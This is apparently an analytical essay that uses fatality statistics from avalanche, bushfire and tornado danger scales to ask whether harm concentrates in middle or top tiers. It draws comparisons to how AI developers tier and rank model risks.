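Australia's fire danger index is closer to the avalanche scale, because it is calculated from wind, temperature, humidity and drought and doesn't depend on what burns. *Environmental circumstances surrounding bushfire fatalities in Australia 1901–2011* (Blanchi, Leonard and colleagues, 2013) covers 260 fires and 825 deaths, and analyses 674 civilian deaths in detail. Over half the deaths occurred where the index was above 100, now the threshold for "catastrophic", the highest of six ratings.

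A second analysis by the same team, *Bushfire fatalities and house loss in Australia* (Blanchi, Leonard and colleagues, 2014), found a higher share using the index at 3 p.m. on the day of the fire. Over 60% of deaths occurred on days when the index was above 100, and only about a quarter on days when it was below 74. Three-quarters of the houses lost also burned on days above 100. In both analyses, the highest tier has more deaths than all the others combined, which makes bushfires a stronger example than tornadoes.

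The Hobart fires of 1967, the Ash Wednesday fires of 1983 and the Victorian fires of 2009 dominate the top category. A count from 1984 to 2008 would have included none of them. Blanchi and colleagues also found that the ten worst of some 40,000 days in the period accounted for 64% of civilian deaths. That figure is less informative than it looks, because picking out the worst days afterwards is bound to produce a large share.

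The researchers applied the current threshold to the whole period, so we can't use these deaths to learn how people respond to a "catastrophic" warning. Australia revised its warnings after the 2009 fires and now stresses leaving early, according to *Life loss database*, a page from CSIRO, the national science agency. If people follow that advice, there could be fewer deaths in the highest tier in future.

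### When people cannot withdraw

A warning removes fewer people from danger when the hazard comes to where they live, as tornadoes and bushfires do, than when they travel to it, as skiers do. Anderson-Frey and Brooks found that nearly 95% of tornado deaths occurred within an active warning. A researcher quoted in Kornei's *Tornado casualties depend more on storm energy than population* (2017) notes that people may have only 10 or 15 minutes to reach a safe place. Some have no safe place at home, and Ashley suggests that the large number of mobile homes may be a key reason for the many deaths in the Southeast.

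On days when the fire danger index exceeded 100, most bushfire deaths occurred inside buildings, over 60% in the first Australian analysis and over 75% in the second. Most of these people were sheltering in their own homes. On milder days, fires more often caught people in the open. Of the 116 people in the second analysis who died outside their own house and whose home address was known, 61% died within 100 metres of home, and nearly half had been trying to evacuate too late. Almost no ski tourers enter avalanche terrain at danger level 4, but residents can avoid a bushfire only if they leave before it arrives.

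Severity also rises much more steeply for tornadoes and bushfires than for skiing accidents, which are about equally bad at every danger level. A deadly EF5 tornado kills about 29 times as many people as a deadly EF0 tornado. The worst AI disasters that developers plan for resemble these hazards in both respects. People could not protect themselves from an engineered pathogen by refusing to use the model that helped design it, and the possible death toll has no obvious limit.

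### Avalanches before the defences

Avalanches can also kill people in their homes, and in Switzerland they used to do so much more often. In the winter of 1950/51 they caught 234 people there and killed 98, about four times the long-term yearly average. SLF's *The avalanche winter of 1951* describes 88 hours of continuous snowfall in January and almost 1,000 damaging avalanches in four days. One avalanche, 300 metres wide, destroyed 23 buildings in the village of Vals and killed 19 people. *Exceptional avalanche situation in January 2018 well handled*, from SLF's parent institute, WSL, puts that winter's deaths in settlements and secured areas at 95, which means hardly any of the victims were on ski tours.

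The five-level scale dates from 1993, so those days have no danger level, but such conditions would presumably have rated 4 or 5. Avalanche deaths may well have peaked at the top of the scale in the 1940s and 1950s. Techel and Zweifel counted the deaths in buildings, on roads and in similar places in those decades, and more than half occurred in the winter of 1950/51. For uncontrolled terrain, where most victims are skiers and mountaineers, Techel, Jarry and colleagues (2016) report in *Avalanche fatalities in the European Alps* a median of only 8 deaths a year between 1946 and 1961. Those deaths were probably spread over several danger levels.

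The argument from success is that few people now die at the top avalanche danger levels, 4 and 5, because the authorities close roads, evacuate houses and protect villages, and that the danger would return if this protection lapsed. The main evidence comes from Techel and colleagues, who studied deaths in "controlled terrain", meaning settlements, roads, railways and ski runs, where an authority is usually responsible for safety. Across the Alps, the median number of deaths there fell from 28 a year in 1970–84 to 2 a year in 2001–15. The likely causes they name are avalanche barriers, building restrictions, explosives that release snow before too much builds up, temporary closures and better-trained local commissions, but they don't measure how much each contributed.

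Recreation also changed the distribution. In uncontrolled terrain in Switzerland, median annual deaths rose from 8 to 26 by the 1980s, during a boom in winter tourism. Across the Alps, the share of avalanche deaths in uncontrolled terrain grew from 72% in 1970–84 to 97% in 2001–15. Deaths therefore probably peak at level 3 now because protection reduced them at the top of the scale while recreation added more in the middle.

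The winter of 1998/99 is evidence that deaths in villages did not fall simply because there were fewer dangerous avalanches. WSL's *Avalanche winter 1999 in Switzerland* reports around 1,400 destructive avalanches, about ten times the annual average, and six days at level 5 in February. The winter of 1950/51 had well over 1,000 destructive avalanches. Deaths in settlements and secured areas fell from 95 in 1950/51 to 17 in 1998/99. The two avalanche counts may not be equally complete, but that drop is far too large for differences in counting to explain.

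The defences could still fail. An avalanche at Evolène killed twelve people in February 1999, and the courts later convicted the mayor and the local safety chief of negligent homicide. Two days after that avalanche, others began to hit Galtür and Valzur, just across the Austrian border, and killed 38 people. Across the Alps, avalanches killed 72 people in settlements or on transport routes that winter.

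Large parts of the Swiss Alps reached level 5 again in January 2018. About 150 avalanches caused damage, but nobody died in settlements or secured areas. SLF's *Avalanche winter 1951* reports that no avalanche in settlement areas went beyond the danger limits on the hazard maps. New buildings are forbidden in the most dangerous mapped zones and must have reinforced walls in the next. Less snow fell than in 1999, so 2018 was an easier test.

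The same article shows how exposure to a rare hazard can grow while the hazard goes unseen. Many of the buildings destroyed in 1950/51 were only 10 or 20 years old, because newcomers had ignored local warnings and built in avalanche paths. SLF calculates that if avalanches hit a place once every 300 years, a building that stands there for 50 years has about a one in six chance of being hit. Similarly, a 1% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe would add up to about 39% over 50 years.

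Top-tier AI models may cause few incidents because developers guard them closely and limit who can use them, as the argument from success would hold, or because the models were never very dangerous. The Swiss record can help to separate these two explanations because many avalanches struck both before and after most of the defences were built. AI has no comparable earlier period in which people used equally capable models without safeguards.

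### Why rank tiers by expected harm?

A ranking by expected harm gives weight to disasters that have not happened yet and lets developers compare very different dangers. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies can divide their safety effort consistently if they express the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage. If companies set capability thresholds separately for each danger, they may accept far more risk in one area than in another without anyone noticing. The researchers also think much of the risk could come from a small number of decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model, which is a reason to concentrate effort on those decisions.

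Caputo and colleagues add that a company can measure its safeguards by expected harm. A company that knows how much each safeguard reduces the risk and what it costs can choose the cheapest combination that brings the risk down to an acceptable level. They also want larger margins of error at higher tiers, because placing a system in too low a tier does more damage there. And they say an extremely capable system may belong in the unacceptable tier, whatever safeguards its developer has added, if attackers can remove them.

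Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators in older industries set one limit on the risk that a particular person dies and another on the risk of accidents that kill a group. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the maximum yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A 1% yearly chance of a million deaths is 10,000 times the most lenient of these limits, for an accident that kills 1,000 times as many people.

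The top tier does not necessarily have the most expected harm, though. If the yearly chance of the million-death event were 0.01%, the top tier would have 100 expected deaths a year, a tenth as many as in the middle.

### Weak estimates and a limited budget

The main objection is that nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe well. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance was below 1%, even if that chance stayed constant, and AI models change within months.

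Risk estimates have to come from models of how a disaster might happen and from expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues call the lack of reliable estimates the main limitation of risk thresholds, and they warn that companies have an incentive to produce low figures. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why methods from other industries don't transfer easily. Engineers can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers, but a neural network doesn't divide into such parts, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered.

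Wisakanto and colleagues propose rough bands for likelihood and severity, such as one for each power of ten. Bands reflect the uncertainty better than a precise figure, but they may not settle which tier has more harm. In the worked example, a band from 0.1% to 1% includes both a likelihood at which the tiers have equal harm and one at which the top tier has ten times as much.

Weak estimates are a poor reason to ignore the top tier. If a yearly chance of 1% and one of 0.01% seemed equally plausible, the expected toll would be 5,050 deaths a year, still five times the toll in the middle. But almost all of that figure comes from the 1% estimate. A ranking by expected harm can therefore depend heavily on which high estimates people take seriously, and there is little evidence to check those estimates against.

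Focusing on the highest tier can also leave too little money and staff for the middle tiers. Koessler and colleagues come close to this point when they warn against neglecting discrimination, disinformation and societal disruption because these harms are harder to measure. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly criticise assessments that cover only the most commonly cited hazards. Both warnings concern what people choose to assess, and neither is evidence that work on catastrophic risk has taken money or staff away from lesser harms. But safety budgets are limited, so the concern is reasonable.

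Even if the top tier has most of the expected harm, the next dollar may do more good elsewhere. In the worked example, a measure that halved middle-tier deaths would save 500 lives a year. Reducing the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.95% would also save 500 lives a year in expectation, but nobody could confirm that the measure had worked. If the first measure were cheaper, it would be the better purchase, even though the middle tier has a tenth as much expected harm as the top tier.

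Middle-tier incidents can also improve estimates of risk in the highest tier. Caputo and colleagues expect minor harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks to appear before major harm, because attackers will be able to exploit weak systems before well-defended ones. They describe the minor attacks as "practical evaluations" that could help predict more serious ones. Koessler and colleagues likewise recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. A developer who ignored the middle tier would lose some of the best available evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

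## The case that the pattern comes from how harm is counted

The arguments for the middle tiers and the top tier both rest on counts of deaths, which some avalanche researchers distrust. The count at each danger level depends on whether people were on or below the slope, where a committee set the boundaries between levels, and which level a forecaster chose before the day began. A change in any of these could shift the level at which deaths peak, even if the snow stayed the same.

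### Where people were

Around Tromsø in northern Norway, 55.8% of avalanche incidents happen in March and April. Boutera Toft, Karlsen and colleagues (2024) also counted skiers in *Who skis where, when?* and found that 56.3% of trips between December and May fall in the same two months. A trip in those months was therefore about as likely to end in an incident as a trip in the rest of the season. Without the trip counts, the incident records could suggest that March and April are especially dangerous, or that skiers get careless in spring. The researchers say that nobody can make well-reasoned decisions from fatality statistics without such background information.

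Canadian researchers met this problem when they designed a safety card for amateurs, after avalanches killed 29 people in western Canada in the winter of 2003, almost twice the usual number. Haegeli, McCammon and colleagues (2006), in *The Avaluator*, would have preferred to base the card on risk, but exposure data were too hard to collect. They instead used a "prevention value", the share of past accidents that would not have happened if the party had followed a given rule. The card's most cautious settings would have prevented up to 98% of past accidents. But Haegeli and colleagues warn that a tool built on accidents alone shows only how often current conditions have turned up in past accidents, and can't predict whether a slope will slide.

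A rule can have a high prevention value because it forbids a lot of skiing. In Tromsø, 40.1% of trips take place at weekends. If weekend trips were no more dangerous than weekday trips, a rule against weekend skiing would still have a prevention value of about 40%.

The Canadian accidents peak at "considerable" whether the trip was in simple or complex terrain. Haegeli and colleagues suggest that the ratings may be too coarse to show a difference, or that amateurs don't choose easier terrain when the danger rises. Most people may also go out when the danger is "considerable", and accident records alone can't rule that out.

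Swiss avalanche data give an idea of how much exposure alone can contribute to the peak. In *On the correlation between a sub-level qualifier refining the danger level*, Techel, Mayer and colleagues used an updated version of Winkler's GPS data, with 379 accidents and about 976,000 points in avalanche terrain from the five winters up to 2020/21. Of the points, 27% were at level 1, 54% at level 2, 19% at level 3 and 0.2% at level 4. Of the accidents, 39% were at level 2 and 55% at level 3. If the danger level made no difference to risk, the accidents would have had the same distribution as the points, with more than half at level 2.

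So accidents would peak in a middle tier even if the ratings were meaningless. The extra risk at level 3 moves the peak up by one level.

### Counting the people who came home

Toft, Widforss and colleagues (2024) report in a conference paper on the Tromsø project that they first tried to count skiers with mobile phone data. They gave up on the method because the phone company's estimates had a median error of 6.5 kilometres and often put skiers in valley bottoms or along roads and fjords.

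They then put up signs at popular trailheads with devices that detect the avalanche transceivers skiers carry, and recorded 56,760 trips over two seasons. They checked the devices against about 100,000 time-lapse photographs. The signs recorded 87 signals for every 100 people where most skiers passed only once, and 192 where skiers had to pass again on the way back. The researchers can correct for this, but they don't yet know what share of trips start at the monitored trailheads, so they can't calculate a fatality rate for the region. Langford, Haegeli and Rupf (2020) reviewed the available monitoring methods and found that none of them alone gives a complete picture of backcountry use.

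In *Tracking the slopes*, Schäfer, Techel and colleagues (2026) studied Switzerland using more than 6,800 GPS tracks and over 8 million clicks on a website for planning ski tours. Clicks on one day correlated fairly well with tours on the next. The researchers trained a model on each dataset to estimate how activity changes with the danger level when the weather, the day of the week and other conditions stay the same. From level 2 to level 3, activity fell by 7% in the track model and rose by 4% in the click model. Earlier studies had found 90% to 110% more touring at level 2 than at level 3.

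These results may not conflict. Level 3 often follows a snowstorm, and bad weather keeps people at home regardless of the bulletin. The earlier counts probably include that effect, whereas Schäfer and colleagues tried to remove it, so their estimate is the better guide to how much the danger level itself changes behaviour. But calculating risk requires the number of people who were actually out, for whatever reason.

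Both datasets have biases. The GPS tracks cover perhaps one tour in 2,000, and people who upload them may not be typical. The website sorts its routes by avalanche risk and marks them in colour, which steers users towards safer ones. Users also click on more tours in dangerous conditions than they ski.

Even a good measure of exposure can mislead if it combines groups that face different risks. Winkler, Fischer and Techel, in *Avalanche risk in winter backcountry touring*, used three national surveys to estimate how many days Swiss residents spent touring. Between two eleven-year periods, centred on about 1999 and 2010, yearly deaths rose by a third, from 6.5 to 8.6. Touring days rose by a factor of 2.5, so the risk per day fell by almost half. But the risk to skiers hardly changed. The average fell mainly because many more people had taken up snowshoeing, which was about a sixth as deadly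 per day as ski touring.

### Where the lines are drawn

The share of deaths in the middle also depends on how many tiers there are and where they begin. SLF's shares of avalanche deaths, from level 1 to level 5, are 5%, 30%, 50%, 10% and 1%. Someone who wanted a scale with only three tiers could combine them in either of these ways:

| Levels in each tier | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
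|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2; 3; 4 and 5 | 35% | 50% | 11% |
| 1; 2; 3, 4 and 5 | 5% | 30% | 61% |

The deaths are the same in both rows, but harm appears concentrated in the middle tier on one scale and in the top tier on the other. Anyone with detailed enough records can give the middle tier half of the deaths in any hazard by setting the lower boundary so that a quarter of the deaths fall below it and the upper boundary so that a quarter fall above it.

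Nobody drew the avalanche levels with that aim. According to Müller, Techel and Mitterer (2025), in *The EAWS matrix, a decision support tool*, the five-level European scale of 1993 largely follows Swiss definitions from 1985. Its levels describe the snowpack and the avalanches to expect, not deaths. Before 1993, the Alpine countries had their own scales with six to eight levels. An eight-level scale would have spread the deaths more thinly, and quite possibly no single level would have had half of them.

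AI developers also change their scales. OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels from its Preparedness Framework, so models that would have been rated medium are now grouped with everything else below High. Any harm from them would now count towards the bottom tier instead of a middle one.

### Differences within a level

Each avalanche danger level covers a range of conditions, so Swiss forecasters now add a minus, an equals sign or a plus to show whether the danger is at the bottom, middle or top of the level. The rating can drop from 3+ after heavy snowfall to 3= and then 3− as the snow stabilises over a few days, SLF's Pierre Huguenin explains in Swissinfo's *New detailed Swiss avalanche danger scale helps assess risks*.

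Forecasters had recorded these sub-levels internally since the winter of 2016/17, before SLF began to publish them. Techel and colleagues used them to divide up the GPS points and accidents:

| Forecast | Share of GPS points | Accidents | Accidents per 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.3% | 20 | 0.1 |
| 2− | 23.7% | 35 | 0.2 |
| 2= | 18.6% | 56 | 0.3 |
| 2+ | 11.5% | 56 | 0.5 |
| 3− | 10.7% | 91 | 0.9 |
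| 3= | 6.5% | 82 | 1.3 |
| 3+ | 1.5% | 37 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 2 | 1.3 |

(Level 1 has no sub-levels, and level 4 had too few accidents to divide.)

The risk is 2.8 times as high at 3+ as at 3−, a bigger difference than between 2+ and 3−, even though 3− and 3+ belong to the same level. The same pattern is clearer in avalanches that release without a skier. The researchers' index of their number and size was 1.3 at 2+, 1.6 at 3− and 13.4 at 3+.

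Accidents still peak at 3−, in the middle of the range, but 3− has only 24% of them. The lead of level 3 as a whole depends heavily on its lower boundary. Raising that boundary by a third of a level, so that 3− counted as part of level 2, would have moved the peak to level 2, with 238 of the 379 accidents (63%) compared with 119 (31%) at level 3. Lowering it by a third of a level, so that 2+ counted as part of level 3, would have given level 3 70% of the accidents.

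The upper boundary matters much less for ski tourers. If 3+ had been counted as part of level 4, level 3 would still have had the most accidents, with 173 compared to 147 at level 2 and 39 at level 4.

### Forecasters disagree

No instrument measures the avalanche danger level, so forecasters judge it from snowpack stability, the number of avalanche-prone places and avalanche size. To update a table that helps forecasters choose a level, Müller and colleagues asked forecasters across Europe to assign one to each of 45 combinations of these factors. With some earlier responses and two data-based studies, they had 76 completed tables from 12 countries.

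A clear majority agreed on the level for only 18 of the 45 combinations. On average, the most popular level received 67% of the votes. Agreement was highest for the mildest combination (97%) and the most severe (99%). It was also high, at around 85%, for two combinations that closely match the official descriptions of levels 3 and 4. Some of the disagreement was between countries. Scottish forecasters gave level 5 to five combinations on average, while Swiss and Norwegian forecasters gave it to only two.

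Published forecasts vary in the same way. *Spatial consistency and bias in avalanche forecasts* (Techel, Mitterer and colleagues, 2018) compared neighbouring regions of the Alps over four winters. Neighbours had the same danger level about 90% of the time when they shared a forecast centre, and about 60% of the time when they didn't. Different weather can't fully explain this, because three centres in Lombardy issued forecasts for partly overlapping areas and agreed 63% of the time.

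The centres differed most in how often they used levels 4 and 5. In one Lombard region between three Swiss ones, the local centre forecast these levels on 5.2% of days, while the Swiss forecast them on less than 1.2% of days in those neighbouring regions. An accident in those mountains might therefore be recorded at level 4 on one side of the border and level 3 on the other.

Techel and colleagues think part of the variation comes from the size of the regions. A forecaster who must give a large region a single level may choose the highest level anywhere in it, which makes level 4 more common. In parts of the south-western Alps, dangerous conditions also tended to last longer.

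### Do raters prefer the middle?

People who rate things on a scale often avoid its ends, a habit psychologists call central tendency bias. If forecasters do this, they will rate some days that are really level 4 as level 3, and the deaths on those days will count towards the middle of the scale. A few such days could matter, because a level 4 day is nearly three times as deadly as a level 3 day.

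There is little evidence that avalanche forecasters have a central tendency bias. Techel and colleagues found that levels 2 and 3 made up about 80% of forecasts in the Alps. The bias would produce this pattern, but so would conditions that are usually moderate and rarely extreme. Müller and colleagues also tell forecasters to choose the higher level when the evidence supports two equally, which works against the bias at the top of the scale. However, the same rule turns borderline level 2 days into level 3 days, so it may still add to the count in the middle.

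Even if forecasters often underrated level 4 days, Swiss deaths would still peak at level 3. Suppose they rated a third of true level 4 days as level 3, and those days were as deadly as other level 4 days. Correcting the mistake would raise level 4's share of deaths from 10% to 15% and lower level 3's from 50% to 45%. Mistakes between levels 2 and 3 could affect the result more. If a fifth of the deaths recorded at level 3 had happened on days that were really level 2, each of those levels would account for 40% of deaths.

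Mistakes of this kind do happen. Techel and colleagues cite a comparison of forecasts with the judgments of trained observers who had spent the day in the mountains. When two observers in the same small region agreed on the danger level, the forecast differed from theirs 19% of the time. In most of those cases, the forecast sub-level was the one closest to the observers' level, so many of the mistakes were near a boundary.

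### The rise in risk that remains

Better counting has not made the difference between levels 2 and 3 disappear. Winkler and colleagues had found the risk per GPS point to be 3.2 times as high at level 3 as at level 2, and in the updated data it is about four times as high. (The two datasets share several winters, so the newer figure is only partly independent.)

The risk per tour also rises from level 2 to level 3 under a much less favourable assumption about exposure. Schäfer and colleagues estimate that the number of people touring on an average day changes little between the two levels. If they are right, a tour at level 3 was still roughly 1.3 to 2 times as likely to end in an accident as one at level 2, based on Winkler's accident counts and SLF's figures for how often each level applies. This increase is much smaller than the one estimated above.

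Some of the evidence doesn't depend on counting skiers. Techel and colleagues compared the forecasts with a computer model that classes simulated snow profiles as stable or unstable. Forecasters also look at the simulations, but they had not used this model. The model classed 11% of the profiles as unstable at level 2, 40% at level 3 and 75% at level 4. The researchers' index of natural avalanches was about five times as high at level 3 as at level 2, and nearly ten times as high at level 4 as at level 3.

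Regrouping can't reverse this order either. The risk in a combined tier is an average of the risks in its levels, so if risk rises from level to level, it also rises from tier to tier wherever the boundaries are. Regrouping can change which tier has the most total harm, however, because total harm also depends on how much activity each tier contains. AI incident records lack a base rate, so a tier's share of incidents is weak evidence of how dangerous its systems are. A developer could shift the peak in incidents to another tier by moving a threshold, even if every model's risk per task stayed the same.

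## Do people misjudge middle ratings?

A ski tour is riskier at avalanche danger level 3 ("considerable") than at level 2 on every estimate so far, and people still go. Those who think harm is concentrated in the middle tiers often argue that skiers underestimate the danger because "considerable" sounds average. If the pattern comes mostly from how harm is counted, it can occur without anyone misreading the rating. The question matters less to those who think harm is concentrated at the top, because a catastrophe also affects people who never saw a rating.

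Clearer labels could save lives if skiers misread the middle rating. They would achieve little if skiers know the risk and accept it.

### Equal steps on a scale that steepens

North American avalanche services have used the five-level danger scale since 1994, but researchers long paid more attention to how forecasters produce the ratings than to how skiers read them. In *A user perspective on the avalanche danger scale*, Morgan, Haegeli and colleagues (2023) analysed 3,195 responses to an online survey of people in Canada and the United States, most of them ski tourers or snowboarders. For each danger level, respondents used two sliders to mark the mildest and most severe conditions they associated with it, on a line from 0 (no avalanche hazard at all) to 100 (widespread, large natural avalanches that reach the valley).

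The researchers sorted 2,684 usable answers by the shape of the line through the midpoints. About 65% of people saw severity rising in roughly equal steps. Another 28% thought the steps get smaller towards the top. Only 7% drew steps that grow, which is how forecasters understand the scale. (The two groups that the researchers label linear make up 61%. The 65% appears to include a small group whose steps shrink only slightly.)

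The largest group, 46% of the sample, placed "considerable" almost exactly halfway. The table compares their average answers with a scale that ends at the same point but doubles in severity at each level.

| | Low | Moderate | Considerable | High | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group's answers | 10 | 29 | 49 | 70 | 91 |
| Severity doubling at each level | 6 | 11 | 23 | 45 | 91 |

Doubling is a cautious assumption, since Morgan and colleagues cite studies in which danger or risk grows two- to fourfold per level. Even with doubling, these readers rate "considerable" too high compared with the top of the scale. They misjudge the step up from "moderate", seeing "considerable" as 1.7 times as severe, whereas in the Swiss GPS data the risk is three to four times as high.

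Whether people underrate level 3 (considerable) therefore depends on which end of the scale they start from. Most people probably start from the bottom, because low, moderate and considerable made up 91% of Avalanche Canada's ratings between 2010 and 2019. A skier who has enjoyed many moderate days and assumes the step from moderate to considerable is the same size as the step from low to moderate will underrate it.

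One referee of Morgan and colleagues' paper doubted that the sliders measured perception of danger at all. To answer correctly, people would have to work out points on an exponential curve and then spread a range around each, and the referee feared this tested their maths and graph skills. Forecasters had not answered the same question, so there was no known correct answer to compare with. The referee added that the curves hardly differ in practice, since all of them have steps of about 15 to 20 points.

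The shape people drew had no obvious effect on how they said they used the ratings, which is the result that fits the misreading theory least well. If seeing equal steps led people into danger, those people should be more willing to go out at the higher levels than people who saw the steps growing. The differences between the shapes may have been too small for such an effect to appear, but the survey is still weak evidence that a linear reading causes accidents.

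### Where the rating alone is enough

The same survey asked people how each danger level affects their decision to go into the backcountry. They could say that they go mainly because of the rating, that they decide based on the avalanche problems and other forecast details, or that the rating alone keeps them away. An extreme rating alone keeps 90.7% of them at home, and 62.0% stay home at both high and extreme. About a third go out at "low" mainly because of the rating.

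Morgan and colleagues don't give a single percentage for "considerable", but they sorted respondents with similar habits into six groups. The four largest contain 90% of the sample.

| Share of respondents | Low | Moderate | Considerable | High | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31.3% | rating | forecast details | forecast details | stay home | stay home |
| 27.9% | rating | rating | forecast details | stay home | stay home |
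| 17.0% | rating | rating | forecast details | forecast details | stay home |
| 13.7% | forecast details | forecast details | forecast details | forecast details | about half stay home |

(Each row describes what a typical member of the group mainly relies on.)

"Considerable" is the only level at which all four groups respond the same way, by turning to the details. At the ends of the scale, most people can decide from the rating alone, but in the middle they have to work out for themselves whether to go and where.

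The official advice has the same structure. Avalanche Canada's *Danger Ratings* tells people to avoid all avalanche terrain when the danger is high. When it is considerable, it tells them to avoid "many slopes" and use planning tools to choose among the rest. It calls decisions "challenging" at both moderate and considerable, and warns that the danger may be less obvious at considerable than at high.

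None of this is a misreading, because forecasters want people to look beyond the number at level 3 ("considerable"). But safety then depends on skill in a way that it doesn't at level 4 ("high"), when a beginner can be as safe as a guide by staying at home. Among respondents who go out on 20 days a year or fewer, 72% belonged to the two groups that stay at home at "high", compared with 44% of those who go out more often. Less experienced people thus tend to stay at home at "high" but still go out at "considerable", when they have to make the hard decisions themselves.

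Behaviour in the mountains fits these answers fairly well. Morgan and colleagues cite work by Eyland, who found from permit requests and parking data that 70% to 90% of recreational use in Glacier National Park, British Columbia, took place when the danger was rated moderate or considerable. People treated those two levels much alike when deciding whether to go, and seemed to regard "high" as significantly more dangerous. Schäfer's Swiss estimates, which adjust for the weather, also show little change between levels 2 and 3. But the survey answers are self-reported, and the sample leans towards keen skiers with an interest in avalanche safety.

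### Is "considerable" the wrong word?

Bulletin users remember the middle rating well, which is some evidence that they don't find it especially hard to grasp. When Morgan's team asked them to type out the levels in order, 92.7% recalled the middle one, "considerable", compared with 86.2% for "high" and 83.3% for "extreme". Only "moderate" did better, at 97.0%. An earlier exercise in the survey had shown people the words "moderate" and "considerable", which may have helped, but 91.8% also recalled "low", which the exercise hadn't shown.

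People who don't normally consult bulletins had more trouble with "considerable". The researchers asked them to sort the five words, given in random order, by severity. Of the 35 people who completed the task properly, 26 got the order right. Seven of the nine wrong answers misplaced "considerable". Five people swapped it with "high", ranking it as more severe than it is, and two swapped it with "moderate". With numbers this small, the direction of the error could be chance, but the test doesn't support the idea that newcomers take "considerable" too lightly.

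Users of Scotland's avalanche service disagree about what "considerable" means. *SAIS User Survey* (Ebert and Comerford, 2021) collected 1,193 responses from them, 715 of them complete. About four in ten thought the word means that one person could possibly trigger an avalanche, and about as many thought it means that one person is likely to. Half took "high" to mean that triggering is very likely, when the usual definition is "likely". On average, respondents overestimated the risk at each level. The sample probably leans towards advanced users, but a vague word can evidently make people too cautious as well as not cautious enough.

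Better evidence against the word "considerable" comes from the revision of the North American scale. Statham, Haegeli and colleagues (2010) explain in *The North American Public Avalanche Danger Scale* that fifteen years of use had revealed many faults in the old version, most notably that it was unclear about conditions where avalanches were unlikely but would have severe consequences. The polling firm Ipsos Reid tested new descriptions of the levels in March 2009, with 4,423 participants according to PisteHors' *North America updates avalanche danger scale*. People who saw only the new description of level 3 chose more cautious terrain than they had with the old one. When the pollsters added the word "considerable", Morgan and colleagues report, people went back to their original choices.

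The word "considerable" undid the improvement. The reason may be habit more than the word's dictionary meaning, since people who had skied for years on "considerable" days already had a settled idea of what they could do on them. Either way, the result suggests that writing a better definition under a label may not correct how people read it.

Replacing the word can force people to relearn the scale. PisteHors reports a Norwegian proposal to call the five levels low, moderate, high, very high and extreme, which would have made the middle level "high". The North Americans rejected it because skiers would have had to relearn what "high" meant.

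European avalanche warning services are revising their danger scale, and more than 18,000 people answered a survey on its wording in 2026. SLF's *Thank you 18000 times!* reports, in a first selection of results, that between one and two in ten respondents took "generally safe avalanche situation" to mean that there is no chance of triggering an avalanche. Forecasters use the phrase to mean that avalanches are very unlikely. Because it describes low danger, this misreading shouldn't count as evidence about the middle of the scale.

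Another answer in the same survey may matter more for the middle levels. One in ten respondents, and 15% of those in German-speaking regions, thought a small avalanche of the kind that usually only carries a person along can't be fatal. Someone who believes this would underrate the danger on level 2 days when small snowdrifts are the main hazard, even if they understood the word "moderate" well.

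### Knowing the level but not the slopes

If level 3 leaves the decision to the skier, the details in the bulletin matter most at that level. *The German Alpine Club (DAV) Ski Touring Study* (Streicher, Hummel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ski tourers know those details. Over two winters, researchers at two car parks in the Austrian Alps asked 112 groups (345 people) returning from tours what that day's bulletin had said. The results by danger level cover 86 of the groups, six of them at level 1.

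| What the group knew | Level 2 (42 groups) | Level 3 (38 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| The danger level | 86% | 97% |
| All the avalanche problems | 55% | 74% |
| Altitude of the dangerous places | 41% | 28% |
| Compass direction of the dangerous slopes | 43% | 36% |
| Type of terrain | 39% | 26% |
| Steepness | 26% | 14% |

Groups knew the rating better at level 3 than at level 2. At level 3, all but one of the 38 groups named it correctly, so ignorance of the rating can't explain much of what goes wrong there. But groups knew less about where the danger was. On average, 37% could fully describe each feature of the dangerous places at level 2, and only 26% could at level 3.

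An innocent explanation is that someone who has watched the weather knows a west wind during snowfall loads east-facing slopes, and may ski accordingly without remembering the bulletin's exact wording. Streicher and colleagues make much the same point, and they found no significant link between how well a group knew the bulletin and how much risk it took.

The paper's findings on behaviour are less clear than its summary of them. According to the conclusion, groups tended to choose tours with a higher risk potential at level 3, but the researchers' own test found practically the same score at both levels (5.76 and 5.71). The groups did behave less appropriately at dangerous places, for instance by not keeping a distance between members. Their score for appropriate behaviour fell from 7.3 at level 2 to 6.1 at level 3, a difference that only just reached significance on what appears to be a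 one-sided test. The researchers did no surveys at level 4, so the study can't show whether level 3 is special or whether knowledge of the details simply gets worse as danger rises.

Still, the study shows more precisely than the surveys where people probably go wrong. Most tourers know that the danger is considerable, but they have more trouble applying that knowledge to a particular slope, as the middle rating requires. The groups in the study judged whether the tour as a whole was feasible and roughly noted one or two critical spots, but they rarely planned for each dangerous place individually.

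### What people do with a middle warning

Laboratory experiments on alarms record what people do rather than what they say, and some compare a yes/no alarm with a graded one that has a middle stage. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk had 44 students run a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated orders for chemicals while an automatic system checked 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. The system flagged 68 containers, and students had five seconds to decide whether to repair each one, based only on the alert. They lost the same number of points for repairing a good container as for letting a faulty one through.

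Each student worked with one of three alarm systems. All three flagged the same number of containers and were equally good at detecting faults. They differed only in how finely they graded the alerts. The students knew how often each kind of alert was right.

| Alarm system | Alert | Share of alerts that were right | Alerts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | red alarm | 43% | 68 | 38 |
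| Three-stage | yellow warning | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Three-stage | red alarm | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| Four-stage | yellow warning | 18% | 34 | 1 |
| Four-stage | amber warning | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| Four-stage | red alarm | 88% | 16 | 16 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with the four-stage system and the most with the yes/no alarm. The gain came from fewer needless repairs. The number of faults they missed didn't differ significantly.

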